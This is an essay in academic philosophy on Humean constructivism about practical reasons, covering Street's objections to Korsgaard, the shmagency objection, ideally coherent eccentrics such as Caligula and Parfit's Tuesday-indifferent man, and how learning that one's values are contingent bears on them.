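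Korsgaard rests the fifth premise on the claim that reasons, like the meanings of words, cannot be private. She does not rest it on consistency, which requires me to admit only that if my humanity makes my ends reasons for me, yours makes your ends reasons for you. We could both admit this and remain permanently at odds. Her argument draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that nobody could have a language that only he could ever understand. If I call your name as you walk past, I give you a reason to stop, and you will probably feel that you owe me an excuse if you don't. Suppose you are tormenting a stranger, and he asks how you would like it if someone did that to you. You realise that you would resent it and think your tormentor obliged to stop. You could avoid applying this to yourself only by refusing to see yourself as one person among others, and Korsgaard thinks you gave up that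 option when you heard his words as words.

This overstates what understanding requires. To understand the stranger, you only have to recognise that he wants you to stop and thinks you should. A torturer can recognise both and enjoy the torture more because of them.

### Street's objections

Street accepts part of the argument. According to Katsafanas (2018), in *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*, she agrees that nobody can value something while thinking, in full awareness, that there is no reason at all to value it. She therefore agrees that we can ask for the reason behind any particular value. She begins to disagree at the third premise, where Korsgaard moves from questioning one identity to questioning whether it matters to have any.

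A doctor who wonders why she should care about medicine can appeal to her concern for the sick or her love of difficult work. She can question these values too, by appealing to other values. But if she asks whether it matters that she takes anything at all to be a reason, she has set aside all her values and has nothing left to answer with. Korsgaard thinks she has to answer that it does. In a passage quoted by the Kantian philosopher Bagnoli, Street objects that this is inconsistent with constructivism, since constructivists hold that there are no facts about reasons apart from the standpoint of someone who already takes things to be reasons. Street thinks the most we can seek is a "coherent web of interlocking values", in which each value is supported by others and none supports them all.

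Another objection concerns the word "must" in the fourth premise. Korsgaard might mean that there is a reason to value humanity that holds regardless of what anyone values, but that would be realism. Or she might mean that someone who values nothing is not an agent, just as someone without children is not a parent. Street accepts a claim of this kind, but points out that it gives nobody a reason to do anything, in the same way that the definition of a parent does not give childless people a reason to have children.

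She does not go on to attack the fifth premise, because she thinks the argument has already failed by then.

A realist can also challenge the fourth premise. If health is valuable in itself, a doctor's work can matter because of what it does for her patients, and we need not trace its value back to her. Robert Stern observes in *The Value of Humanity* that the argument relies heavily on Korsgaard's separate case against realism. Street rejects realism too, so she cannot make this objection. But she can say that medicine matters to the doctor because of other things the doctor values, so the explanation still need not end with the value of humanity.

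### Humanity as citizenship

In *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard (2021) offers new defences of the two steps that critics have found hardest to accept. Her earlier argument seemed to assume that whatever makes all other value possible must itself be valuable, and many readers could not see why. She now thinks she can do without this assumption. We value people by treating what matters to them as worth pursuing or protecting. If I help a friend learn the cello simply because she has set her heart on it, I show that I value her. People treat their own interests as worth pursuing simply because the interests are theirs, so they already value themselves.

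This describes most people fairly well, but it is less clear that every agent fits it. Ann may think that counting blades of grass matters and that she herself does not. Korsgaard would reply that the counting matters only because it matters to Ann. Street can agree and still deny that Ann must therefore value herself, because the attitude that makes the counting valuable for Ann need not be an attitude towards Ann herself.

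The harder question is why I could not value only my own humanity. Korsgaard answers by distinguishing a valuable property from what she calls a normative standing. Intelligence is a valuable property, and a man who is proud of his may solve puzzles to sharpen it and avoid drugs that would damage it without caring about anyone else's. Citizenship is a normative standing. If I say that I may vote here because I am a citizen, I can't sensibly deny that you may vote too if you are also a citizen. Korsgaard interprets Kant as treating humanity like citizenship. When I choose an end, I claim the authority to make it worth pursuing, and since I claim this authority as a human being, I have to grant it to you. On this view, using force on you is like taking away your vote, and deceiving you is like tampering with your ballot.

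With this comparison, the fifth premise is easier to understand and no longer depends on what happens when we hear someone speak. But citizens can claim votes from one another because they live under a law that gives every citizen a vote. The egoist denies that any such law connects him with other people. He can pursue his ends without claiming that they are goods everyone should respect. He may just care about them, and expect others to resist him if they care about different things. Korsgaard thinks that in acting we treat what is good for us as good absolutely. Someone who accepts this will find it hard to stop at his own good. She argues that he can't even stop at humanity, because we share many of the interests we treat this way, such as freedom from suffering, with other animals. A Humean will say that an agent doesn't need to claim that what is good for him is good absolutely.

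### Means to any action whatever

One possible reply to Street's complaint about "must" is that she herself starts from what valuing is and concludes that the traveller has a reason to fly to Rome. If she can derive a reason from a conceptual truth, it seems that a Kantian should be able to do the same.

Kantians who follow the American philosopher Alan Gewirth have developed this reply. They start with a form of the means-end principle that allows a person to give up the end instead of taking the means. Most means are necessary only for particular ends, but some are necessary for doing anything at all. I cannot play chess or start a family unless I am alive, and even someone who intends to kill himself has to be alive to do it. So I have a reason to want to be alive, whatever my ends are. This reason is instrumental because it depends on my having ends, but it is also categorical because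 it doesn't depend on which ends I have.

This is a problem for Street because she would lose her own theory of reasons if she rejected the means-end principle, but accepting it means admitting that some reasons may hold for every agent. Allowing agents to give up the end instead of taking the means doesn't help her either, because nobody can give up all their ends and remain an agent.

Street could admit that agents have instrumental reasons to stay alive without giving up much, because these reasons are so slight. Her imagined creature that values only dying has a reason to stay alive only until it has eaten the poisonous plant. Being alive is also a means to acting, but not to every end. A man who wants only for his family to receive his life insurance may get what he wants by dying.

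Defenders of the argument admit that its result so far is close to trivial. They suggest that agents also need other things, including a good deal of freedom and perhaps laws that keep each person from being subject to another's will. But a tyrant needs his own freedom to act, not his subjects', so the argument has to be extended to other people. Gewirth reasons that if I claim the means of action just because I am an agent, I imply that being an agent is enough to support such a claim, and I contradict myself if I refuse it to you. Korsgaard rejects arguments of this kind because they show only that you have the same reason to protect your freedom as I have to protect mine, which leaves open whether I have any reason to protect yours. Gewirth's followers therefore have a better argument than Korsgaard's that there are reasons every agent shares, but they still need something like her fifth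 premise.

### Between agency and particular values

So far agency seems to commit people to very little, but it doesn't follow that everything else depends on what each individual happens to value. Walden argues in *Practical Reason Not as Such* (2018) that Street and Korsgaard both overlook what lies between "practical reason as such", which every possible agent shares, and particular attitudes such as a preference for Darjeeling in the afternoon.

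Walden compares this middle ground to English grammar. It is contingent, unlike the features any language must have, yet speakers don't choose it as they choose what to say, and it shapes whatever they say. Social norms work in a similar way once people have absorbed them. Someone who joins the queue at a museum usually hasn't weighed the advantages of queuing. He sees a line of people as something to wait in, and walking past them never occurs to him. The human body plays a comparable role. When we want a sip of tea, we start by asking how to get the cup to our lips, rather than considering every logically possible way of getting it, including teleportation, and then ruling most of them out.

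Walden argues that such factors help to determine what reasons people have. Igor lives in a society with a strict code of honour, and someone has insulted him. We would expect a constructivist to say that Igor has a reason to challenge the man to a duel. But Street's rule covers only necessary means, and a duel is not necessary to save Igor's honour. He might humiliate the man in some clever way instead, or persuade his neighbours that honour has nothing to do with revenge. So Igor's values and the facts do not settle whether he has a reason to issue a challenge. Because Street counts a judgment as correct unless something shows it to be mistaken, Walden thinks she would have to treat both "Igor has a reason to issue a challenge" and its denial as correct.

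Street could fill the gap by assuming that Igor has detailed preferences about every alternative. Walden finds this implausible, since Igor has never thought of most of the alternatives and it is obvious to him that he has a reason to fight. Walden argues instead that a duel *is* the necessary means, given the options that the code of honour leaves open to someone who has absorbed it.

The weaker condition that gave Ann a reason to buy a calculator would also give Igor a reason to fight, even though he could save his honour in other ways. Walden's solution also has a disturbing side. He notes that such norms can persist even in people who consciously resist them. A woman who has come to reject the rule that wives defer to their husbands may still never think of contradicting her own. It would be odd to conclude that she has no reason to contradict him, since the rule explains why she overlooks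 that option but doesn't remove it.

This middle ground still matters to the dispute over morality, because any of these factors that nearly all human beings share could give nearly all of us the same reasons, even though agency alone does not. Julia Driver defends a Humean view of this sort. In the passages that Bagnoli quotes, she holds that we can extract reasons that apply to all social beings from their practical point of view, particularly from what evaluating involves for them. She suggests that people may be psychologically bound to treat another person's well-being as at least some reason to act. She also argues that social beings need to make themselves intelligible to one another, which requires them to correct for their own position and judge from a perspective that others can share, much as Hume thought we correct our feelings about people who are near or far away.

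These reasons would be contingent, since they depend on our being social, but they would not vary with each person's tastes. Bagnoli replies that although Humeans of this kind recognise that some moral judgments purport to have authority over everyone, they fail to justify that authority. That is true, though Driver could reasonably say that morality needs authority only over creatures like us. A more serious problem is that the argument may not apply even to all of them. A swindler has to make himself intelligible to his victims, and to do it well he must know how things look to them, but he can do this without caring what happens to them. If concern for others is instead part of what counts as moral behaviour, the swindler does not behave morally, but this gives him no reason to start. Street's objection to Korsgaard applies here too, because a fact about what we call moral is not yet a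 reason for someone indifferent to it.

### The shmagency objection

Constitutivism tries to derive reasons from the nature of agency. Katsafanas explains the strategy with the example of chess. Someone who makes no effort to checkmate her opponent, or at least to draw, is not really playing chess, so anyone who is playing has reason to make moves that bring checkmate closer. Constitutivists look for an aim or principle that is related to action as checkmate is to chess. In her later work, Korsgaard proposes Kant's categorical imperative, because she thinks no other principle fully unifies an agent. David Velleman proposes the aim of understanding what one is doing. Some philosophers think the whole strategy is mistaken.

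David Enoch replied in 2006 that chess players need a reason to play chess. He imagines someone who has heard what agency requires and does not care. This person is happy to be a "shmagent", a being that lacks the defining features of agency but otherwise resembles an agent as closely as possible. Enoch argues that the requirements of agency have no authority over this person unless he has a reason to be an agent rather than a shmagent. If he does have such a reason, constitutivists have not explained where it comes from.

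Many philosophers who think agency commits one to morality argue that nobody can opt out of being an agent. Someone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already looking for reasons, as agents do. Enoch thinks this misses the point, because a person can be stuck in a game and still play it half-heartedly or under protest, without accepting its aim as his own. Similarly, a person might be unable to stop being an agent and still have no reason to be a good one.

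Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, argues that agency could give agents reasons even if nobody had a reason to be an agent. Similarly, we accept that a man who had no good reason to become a father can still have every reason to feed his child. Enoch could answer that this example relies on a belief we already hold, whereas constitutivists are trying to explain where such beliefs get their authority. But the example shows that a role can give people reasons even if they had no reason to take it up. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) also contends that philosophers have greatly overestimated the objection. It argues that both sides are wrong about where agency's norm gets its authority, which does not come from the impossibility of opting out.

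Street's objection to Korsgaard differs from Enoch's, because she does not think that agents need a reason to be agents before they can have reasons to do other things. She could hardly think otherwise, since her own theory is, by Katsafanas's classification, also a form of constitutivism, with valuing in the place of action. A traveller might say that she only "shmalues" being in Rome. She feels and talks much as other travellers do, but she sees no reason to take the only means of getting there. Street has said that such a person does not really value being in Rome. The traveller can agree, and ask why she should value things rather than shmalue them.

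Street can answer that a shmagent may have no reason to be an agent. If the shmagent really values nothing, she has no reasons at all and is not making a mistake. This answer would be disastrous for Korsgaard, who wants to show that an amoral person goes wrong by his own standards. Street never claimed to show this, so the objection does much less damage to her theory. But she still has to explain why the rules of valuing should have authority over people who do value things, and not merely describe them. *Constructing Ourselves as Moral Agents* (Barros 2019) largely endorses Street's theory and treats shmagency as a problem that Humeans need to solve. It also identifies an agent with the set of her coherent values. On that conception, no agent exists apart from her values, so it is hard to see who could be asking whether to have any.

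### Whether constructivism holds from every standpoint

Street denies that any moral conclusion follows from every standpoint, but she thinks that constructivism itself does. Guardo calls this the Kantian basis of her Humean view. By 2016 she was claiming that the Darwinian dilemma is sound from every possible standpoint, and therefore that realists' own assumptions require them to give up realism.

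Street needs this claim to answer the charge that her theory is trivial. If every truth about reasons depends on a standpoint, and constructivism is a truth about reasons, then constructivism is also true only from some standpoint. A realist could then say that it is false from his standpoint and that he need not care what is true from hers. He cannot say this if constructivism also follows from his standpoint.

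Guardo argues that the claim is inconsistent with Street's view of epistemic reasons, the considerations that count in favour of a proposition's truth. Street is a constructivist about these too, so what counts as evidence for a person depends on that person's own standards. But the Darwinian dilemma relies on two such standards. The first is that if our other beliefs make it very likely that most of our value judgments are false, we should conclude that they probably are. The second is that we should choose between scientific hypotheses by their simplicity, clarity and explanatory power, which Street needs in order to show that the adaptive link account is better than the realist's tracking account.

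Guardo imagines a believer called Shannon who does not share these standards. She usually accepts what her other beliefs make likely, but not when the conclusion would leave her severely depressed, as scepticism about value would. This part of the example is questionable because Street distinguishes epistemic reasons from other reasons for belief, and the prospect of depression may be a reason to avoid a belief without being evidence against it. Guardo's case is stronger for the other standard, simplicity. Someone who saw no merit in simple hypotheses would be a poor scientist, but she would still have beliefs. If constructivism about epistemic reasons is correct, she may have no reason to prefer the adaptive link account, in which case the dilemma does not work from her standpoint.

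Street therefore has to give up either her constructivism about epistemic reasons or her claim that constructivism follows from every standpoint. Guardo would give up the second. He thinks the loss is small because actual realists accept the ordinary standards of science, so Street can still argue with them on their own terms. He adds that constructivism might not be a judgment about practical reasons, in which case it could be true even though some possible believers had no reason to accept it.

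## Coherent agents with cruel or strange values

If valuing things does not commit everyone to morality, an agent could be thoroughly cruel without making any mistake about his reasons. Ann, who cares above all about counting grass, is a harmless example of someone with odd but consistent values. Critics of Humean constructivism usually choose a crueller example from the American philosopher Allan Gibbard's 1999 article on Korsgaard's lectures, a character named after the Roman emperor Caligula. As Barros summarises it, Caligula's single policy in life is to make other people suffer as much as possible, and he follows it with perfect coherence.

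Street calls such agents "ideally coherent eccentrics". She discusses them in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), where she accepts that an ideally coherent Caligula could have every reason to torture people.

### What the example has to rule out

An ideally coherent eccentric has cruel or bizarre values that are fully consistent and well informed. The description must exclude every kind of mistake that Street's theory recognises. So Caligula has no false beliefs, and doesn't think that his victims deserve their pain or hardly feel it. His values do not contradict one another, and he takes the means to his ends. He also has no hidden value that his cruelty frustrates, such as a wish to be loved. Even slight pity would make the example fail, because it would give him some reason to stop.

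People often explain cruelty as a misguided pursuit of buried values. In *Subjectivism and moral authority*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith recalls talking to someone who thought the Nazis had really wanted physical and emotional security and had pursued it in a very confused way. She believed they would not have endorsed what they did if they had known more and reflected more. Carlsmith objects that this is very contingent even if true, and he doubts that our condemnation of the Nazis depends on it. Gibbard's Caligula illustrates this doubt clearly because his cruelty has no such explanation.

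Someone might reply that perhaps nobody who fully understood suffering could want to cause it. Parfit considered a similar reply in defense of the theory that a desire gives someone a reason if it would survive clear thinking and knowledge of the facts. This theory seems to imply that a man could have reason to destroy the world rather than scratch his finger. Its defenders might say that no clear thinker would prefer this. If they mean that the preference itself proves that he isn't thinking clearly, they have already judged it irrational, which is inconsistent with their theory. If they are predicting what people would want, the prediction is hard to check, and Parfit thought the preference should count as irrational under a complete theory even if nobody had it. Street would have the same problem if she tried to exclude Caligula, because the rules she finds in valuing are not about anyone's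 pain.

### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Parfit's best-known eccentric is a man whose values are strange but not cruel. He cares equally about all the pleasures and pains in his future except those that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. He knows how much worse the operation will feel, that he is the one who will feel it, and that Tuesday is only part of a conventional calendar. Parfit thinks this pattern of concern is irrational, because the fact that agony will come on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.

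The example is closer to ordinary life than it looks. Parfit compares the man with someone who cares fully about the next twelve months and half as much about everything after that. This person would choose three weeks of pain in thirteen months over two weeks in eleven months. Many people care less about pain the further off it is, though nobody has such a sharp cutoff.

Critics can use both eccentrics in one argument against Street:

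1. However coherent they are, Caligula has reason not to torture people, and the man who ignores Tuesdays has reason to avoid agony next Tuesday.
2. If Humean constructivism is true, fully coherent versions of these agents may have no such reasons, because nothing in their own values supports them.
3. Humean constructivism is therefore false.

Parfit later used an argument of this form against all theories that base reasons on a person's present desires. In T. R. Edward's account of the argument, someone who does not care about future agony still has a reason to avoid it, but these theories imply that he has none. Korsgaard would deny that a coherent agent could be like Caligula, but Street does not. Guardo observes that on Street's view, an ideally coherent Caligula with conclusive reason to torture people for fun is entirely possible. Street therefore has to deny that these agents must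 have the reasons we want to attribute to them.

The man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays is in one respect a harder case for Street than Caligula. Caligula tortures other people, and it is difficult to separate our horror on their behalf from the judgment that he has a reason to stop. Street can share the horror while rejecting the judgment. The other man hurts only himself, so if we still think he is making a mistake, moral condemnation can't explain why we think so.

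### Street's defence

Street argues that our intuition about these agents weakens once we describe them in full, because they are so unlike us. A reader who hears "Caligula" probably pictures a human tyrant who has fears and favourites and craves applause. Such a man is almost certainly acting against some of his own values. Similarly, Barros argues that some of our conviction that Caligula is wrong may be an expectation that he will contradict himself, since one of the main things people do when they disagree about values is look for inconsistencies in the other side's beliefs. Barros doubts that this expectation accounts for all of our conviction.

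There is a little evidence about how people react to outlooks far from their own. Barros cites experiments in which participants often said that neither side in a moral disagreement had to be mistaken, and said so more readily when the two sides came from very different cultures. These results fit Street's prediction, although a large minority still thought that one side had to be wrong. Strangeness may also just leave people unsure what to think, rather than convince them that the stranger is right. Barros knows of no experiment on the Caligula case, where the victims remain people like us however fully we describe Caligula.

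Street's defence of Parfit's man depends on what happens to him when Tuesday comes. As Chappell explains in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Street distinguishes two ways of imagining him.

His preferences might change every week at midnight, so that on Monday he books the agonising operation and on Tuesday he bitterly regrets it and tries to escape. His Monday self is then plotting against his Tuesday self, almost as if a different person took over his body for a day. We may well object to this, but perhaps we are objecting to how one self treats another, as we would if he had booked the operation for his neighbour.

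Alternatively, his preferences might stay the same, so that he is indifferent to Tuesday pain even while he feels it. Street imagines an agent of this sort, whom Chappell calls Indy. Because of a bizarre evolutionary history, Indy becomes detached from pain every Tuesday, like a Buddhist monk walking calmly over hot coals. He feels the pain but doesn't suffer from it in the ordinary way, so it no longer seems foolish of him to schedule his operations for Tuesdays.

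Chappell replies that Indy is not indifferent to Tuesdays as such. Locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain. He may therefore care about how pain feels rather than when it occurs, and anyone would prefer pain at a time when it causes no suffering. To test Parfit's claim, we need a man whose psychology is the same every day and who discounts Tuesday pain only because he thinks of it as Tuesday's. If he wrongly believed it was Wednesday, Tuesday's pain would be as agonising for him as any other.

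Chappell then offers Indy a choice involving a machine that can produce any experience. He can suffer intensely on Tuesday, after his captors brainwash him into thinking it is Wednesday so that he can't detach from the pain, or he can suffer moderately on Wednesday. A man who is truly indifferent to future Tuesdays will choose the intense suffering. If Indy chooses the moderate suffering, he is sane, but he never had the attitude Parfit described. If he chooses the intense suffering, he no longer seems reasonable.

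This is a good objection to the comparison with the monk. Street could accept that a coherent agent might choose the intense suffering and still say that he makes no mistake, but she would have to say this about someone who will suffer as much as anyone else.

She might do better to question whether Parfit's man is coherent. She agrees with Korsgaard that nobody can knowingly value something for no reason, and this man admits that there is nothing special about Tuesdays. If he avoids pain on Wednesday because of how it feels, he ought to be able to say why the same feeling doesn't matter a day earlier. To be fully coherent, he would need to see Tuesdays as important, perhaps as days for rising above concern for oneself. He would then resemble the strict follower of a strange religion, who is less obviously irrational. But this reply works only if his indifference is a kind of valuing. It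 may just be a lack of concern, and people don't need a reason for everything they don't care about.

His future attitudes also cause difficulty. When he is in agony on Tuesday, and thinks it is Wednesday, he will desperately want the pain to stop, and from his standpoint then he plausibly has a reason to end it. But on Monday, when he makes the choice, this desire is not yet part of his standpoint. Barros argues that people have to identify with their future selves, and with those selves' reasons, to do anything that takes time. That may give the man some reason to consider his Tuesday self, whose help he needs with his longer projects, but it gives him no reason to care about a Tuesday on which he will only suffer. Street could guarantee him such a reason only by building concern for one's whole future into the definition of valuing, and she wants to keep prudence out of it.

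So there seems to be at least one possible agent who will suffer terribly, knows it, and on Street's theory has no reason to prevent it. This is counterintuitive, and Street can outweigh the intuition only with her general arguments against realism. A reader undecided about those arguments has good reason to count this case against her theory. Barros reports that several philosophers otherwise sympathetic to constructivism, including Dorsey and Karl Schafer, find Caligula just as hard to accept and have tried to modify the view because of him.

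### What everyone else can do about Caligula

Even if Caligula has reason to torture people, nobody is obliged to let him. Barros points out that stopping him would be our action, so whether we have reason to do it depends on our values, not his. Anyone who cares about his victims has reason to restrain him, by force if nothing else will work. The philosopher Paul Boghossian has asked why I would try to change your mind if I thought your standards were just as correct as mine. Barros answers that your actions may destroy things I value, and I don't need to find an error in your reasoning before I protect them.

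Blame is more complicated, because we normally blame people for ignoring reasons they had. Bernard Williams suggested that blame can sometimes give a person a new reason. For example, a man who sees nothing wrong with mocking a colleague may stop when a friend tells him she thinks less of him for it, because he wants her respect. This will not work on Caligula, who does not want anyone's respect. But people also condemn wrongdoers they have no hope of reaching, partly to show one another what they stand for. Barros calls this "detached blame", a term from Mason (2019). P. F. Strawson drew a related distinction between treating someone as a person to argue with and treating him as something to manage. He thought that we can fight and even negotiate with someone we treat in the second way, but cannot reason with him.

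Barros expects people to mind Caligula less the further he is from anything they can influence, because he then interferes less with what they value. People may feel this way, but it does not follow from the theory. Someone who values the welfare of all human beings has as much to object to in a distant massacre as in a nearby one, even if she has less chance of preventing it.

These replies show that Humean constructivists need not be passive or even tolerant. But Caligula has the same kind of reason to resist us as we have to stop him.

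### Command and counsel

Carlsmith illustrates what seems to be missing with an imaginary AI system called Clippy, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. By stipulation, Clippy would still care about paperclips after unlimited reflection and with a perfect understanding of the facts. You and Clippy come across an empty planet. You want to fill it with joy, love and beauty, Clippy wants to turn it into paperclips, and neither of you will compromise, so you fight. On the views that Carlsmith groups together as subjectivist, which make what an agent should do depend on its own idealized concerns, only your values favour your side, and the fight, viewed impartially, is no different from one between Clippy and Staply, a system that maximises staples.

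Most people can accept this about paperclips, and Carlsmith concedes that Clippy may be too alien for ordinary judgments of right and wrong to apply, which supports Street's claim that strangeness weakens the intuition. But the agents in his other example are human. Some bored men decide it would be fun to rough up a homeless man who sleeps in a nearby alley. They push him down when he tries to run and go on kicking him after a rib breaks. A passer-by tells them to stop. She seems to speak with an authority that binds them whatever they care about. She is doing more than stating her own preference, and she isn't threatening them or advising them about what they would want if they understood themselves better.

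Carlsmith connects this with a distinction between command and counsel, which Stephen Darwall took from Thomas Hobbes. If you are standing on my foot, I can counsel you that the world would be better by your own standards if you moved. I can also command you to get off, and in most circumstances I have the authority to do so. The distinction matters because people can make terrible mistakes without giving anyone the right to command them. Suppose Bob is refusing cancer treatment that he has every reason to accept. It still doesn't seem that a stranger may order him to have it.

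Street's difficulty is therefore wider than the debate about Caligula suggests. Suppose the men in the alley, unlike Caligula, have values that condemn what they are doing. Street can then say that they have reason to stop. But the passer-by who points this out is only giving them advice, as she might to Bob, and the explanation of why they should stop leaves out their victim's claim on them. A critic could grant that every real torturer is wrong by his own standards and still think that Street has misunderstood what is wrong with torture.

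Realists may not do any better. Carlsmith imagines that hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, is objectively true. Someone could then correctly tell the men that they are failing to maximise pleasure, but this too would be counsel. She would be better informed than the men, but we would still need to know why the correct values bind them and what entitles her to demand anything. Carlsmith thinks that realists have more resources for explaining this, but that saying some values are true is not enough to explain it. A realist might add that there are objective truths about what people may demand of one another, but this would supply the authority only by including it among the truths assumed at the start.

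He tentatively suggests that part of the authority comes from norms that a very wide range of agents have strong reason to adopt and enforce. Agents who care about quite different things can all gain from rules that prevent needless conflict and leave each of them room to pursue their own ends. When the passer-by tells the men to stop, she is not just imposing her own tastes, because she speaks on behalf of such rules and treats the men as members of a community who can be expected to follow them.

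This answer works for the men in the alley, because they depend on the same rules when they walk home alone at night. It works less well for Caligula, an emperor with an army. His reason to respect a rule against torture depends on what he would gain from other people's cooperation, and he gains little if he can get everything he wants by force. Carlsmith mentions that agents might choose the norms from an idealized perspective, without knowing which position they would occupy. But Caligula knows he is the emperor, and he would need some reason to deliberate as if he did not. Cooperative norms therefore have the least secure authority over the powerful, who can do the most harm, and Carlsmith himself is unsure how far the idea will go.

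### Whether anyone disagrees with Caligula

Suppose Caligula says that he has reason to torture people, and a visitor says that he has none. On Street's theory, they genuinely disagree, as the butcher and the vegetarian do about Tom. But if Caligula is fully coherent, the theory implies that he is right and the visitor is wrong.

The visitor might instead say that torture is *wrong*, a claim that does not mention anyone's reasons. Street's definition does not specify whose standpoint counts here. Sankaran argues that Street needs to provide a theory of what normative language means, and Schwartz and Velasco complain that constructivists often neglect the question.

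Many relativists have treated "wrong" like the word "today". If I say on 5 October 2015 that today is sunny, and you say a year later that today is not sunny, we haven't contradicted each other. Similarly, the visitor would mean that torture is wrong by her standards, and Caligula would mean that it is not wrong by his. Philosophers call this indexical contextualism, and Barros reports that Street assumes it in unpublished work. Its drawback is that the visitor and Caligula no longer disagree about torture. Each has made a true statement about a set of standards, and each could accept the other's statement. Boghossian adds that these statements are no longer normative, since a person can describe what someone's standards forbid without forbidding anything.

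Some defenders of this view reply that Caligula and the visitor are really arguing about how to use the word "wrong", as people do when they dispute whether a harsh prison regime is "torture". But the visitor would object to what Caligula does even if he agreed to use the word her way.

Barros prefers non-indexical contextualism. On this theory, "torture is wrong" has the same content whoever says it, so the visitor asserts exactly what Caligula denies. The speaker's standards determine only whether the assertion is true. The visitor's assertion is true by her standards, and Caligula's denial is true by his. Max Kölbel has called this a faultless disagreement, in which two people contradict each other and neither has made a mistake.

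Boghossian thinks no such disagreement is possible. If the visitor judges that torture is wrong, she must accept that it is true that torture is wrong, and therefore false that torture is not wrong. Caligula believes that torture is not wrong, so she has to conclude that he is mistaken.

One reply, which Barros takes from Berit Brogaard, separates the truth of what someone said on an occasion from what we can now assert ourselves. If John was a firefighter from 1990 to 2000, someone who said "John is a firefighter" in 1995 spoke truly, but we can't infer that John is a firefighter today. Similarly, the visitor might allow that Caligula's remark is true by the standards that applied when he made it, without agreeing with him. Barros also suggests that she could call his belief false but "accurate", meaning true by his own standards. This is consistent, but calling him accurate means only that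 he has applied his own standards correctly. Gibbard's example stipulated that from the beginning, and people who insist that Caligula is mistaken probably never denied it.

John MacFarlane's rival theory comes closer to what they want. He evaluates each claim by the standards of whoever is assessing it, so nobody can count both sides as accurate. The visitor can say without qualification that Caligula is wrong, but Caligula can say the same of her, and no further standard settles which of them is right. Carlsmith makes this point about every proposal of the kind. We can define "good" so that you speak truly when you say that joy would be good even if you valued only paperclips, but Clippy can then truly say the equivalent about paperclips.

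Barros rejects MacFarlane's theory partly because constructivists are supposed to judge an agent's conduct from that agent's own standpoint. This reason also counts against Barros's own proposal, non-indexical contextualism, which applies the speaker's standards. When Caligula talks about himself, he is both speaker and agent, so it makes no difference whose standards we use. But when the visitor says that Caligula ought not to torture, her statement is true under non-indexical contextualism and false under Street's definition, which applies Caligula's standards.

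The simplest remedy is to say that what Caligula has reason to do depends on his values, while whether his conduct is wrong depends on something else. In *What is Constructivism?*, Sebo (2009) suggests that a person's reasons might depend on her own values, her moral duties on those of her culture, and her legal duties on those of her fellow citizens, and he thinks something like this is closest to the truth. The visitor could then say that Caligula does wrong, and mean it as more than a report of her own feelings, while admitting that he has every reason to do it.

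Many people will find this hard to accept, because they believe that if an act is wrong, everyone has at least some reason not to do it. In Sebo's version, whether an act is wrong also depends on which culture's duties apply, and a court that has grown used to Caligula might not recognize the right ones. Even if it did, Caligula could agree that torture is wrong, as he might agree that it is illegal, without seeing that as a reason not to do it.

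## What learning that one's values are contingent does to them

Anyone who accepts that Caligula might be making no mistake also learns that her own kindness is contingent. Nora, a nurse, has always thought that other people's pain gives her a reason to help them. She reads that sympathy spread among our ancestors because it helped them raise children and keep allies, and she remembers how warmly her parents praised her for it. With different ancestors or parents, she might have felt no sympathy, and she wonders whether she should go on caring.

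She might say any of three things about her values:

1. They have contingent causes.
2. Their truth depends on her having them.
3. Nothing matters.

People easily slide from the top of this list to the bottom, but each step needs a premise of its own.

### What contingent causes show

Plenty of true beliefs have contingent causes. If Nora had been born in the twelfth century, she would probably have believed that the sun goes round the earth, and she would have been wrong. A realist can similarly say that pain would still have mattered if different parents had taught Nora to ignore it. Nora needs an argument such as the Darwinian dilemma, and the assumption that we know something about what is valuable, to conclude that pain's mattering depends on attitudes. She also needs Street's claim that each person's own values determine that person's reasons if she is to conclude that it depends on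 *her* attitudes.

Nora's discovery might still be a reason for doubt. Katia Vavova, whose argument Katzke examines in *Debunking Debunking's Debunkers*, distinguishes two rules for beliefs under suspicion. Under the milder rule, we should give up a belief if we have independent reason to think it mistaken. Under the much stricter one, we should give up a belief whenever we have no independent reason to think it true. The strict rule would make us stop trusting our eyes, since we cannot check our senses without using them. Parfit compares it to a despot's demand that we show a clock to be right while assuming nothing about the time. Under the milder rule, the fact that Nora might have turned out differently is not enough. She needs evidence that her upbringing misled her, and she cannot recognise such evidence without some idea of what is right.

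Constructivists have even less to fear from the history of their values. Katzke points out that they need not regard evolution as a bad influence on moral belief. If the truth about Nora's reasons follows from the values she has, the process that gave her those values cannot have led her away from that truth. So learning how she came by her values, which would worry her most if she were a realist, should worry her less if she is a constructivist. She may reply that she is worried because constructivism makes the truth of her values depend on her having them, and values that depend on her don't seem to matter at all.

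### Whether mattering has to be objective

A Swiss student staying with the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare read Albert Camus's novel *The Stranger* and decided that nothing mattered. Hare asked him whose concern he was talking about. Hare thought that to say something matters is to express concern for it, and the student was plainly concerned about several things. The student accepted this and ate a hearty breakfast the next morning. Parfit (2006), in *Normativity*, replied that Hare did not understand what Parfit calls the reason-implying use of "matters", in which something matters if we have reasons to care about it, and merely caring about it is not enough.

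Kahane's *If Nothing Matters* (2017) shows how the student might have been right. If nothing matters objectively, and to matter is to matter objectively, then nothing matters. Hare would say that the student misunderstood the word "matters", because it does not refer to anything objective. Parfit thinks that the student understood the word but was wrong that nothing matters, because suffering matters objectively. J. L. Mackie, an Australian philosopher who denied that there are objective values, saw that realists like Parfit could be right about what the word means even if nothing matters objectively. In that case, the student's interest in breakfast would not show that anything matters.

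This is why Parfit thought that his opponents' theories led to nihilism. Street's reply is in the title of her chapter for the volume of critical essays on his work, "Nothing 'Really' Matters, but That's Not What Matters". She agrees that nothing matters independently of everyone's attitudes. Nihilism follows only if mattering has to be independent of attitudes, and she denies that it does. She accuses Parfit of conflating the claim that there are normative truths, and that we have some idea what they are, with the claim that these truths are independent of our attitudes, and she accepts only the first.

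Street thinks that Nora's patients matter because their pain gives her reasons, given everything she values. Street's view differs from Hare's because it implies that Nora could be wrong about whether they matter on a day when exhaustion has left her feeling nothing.

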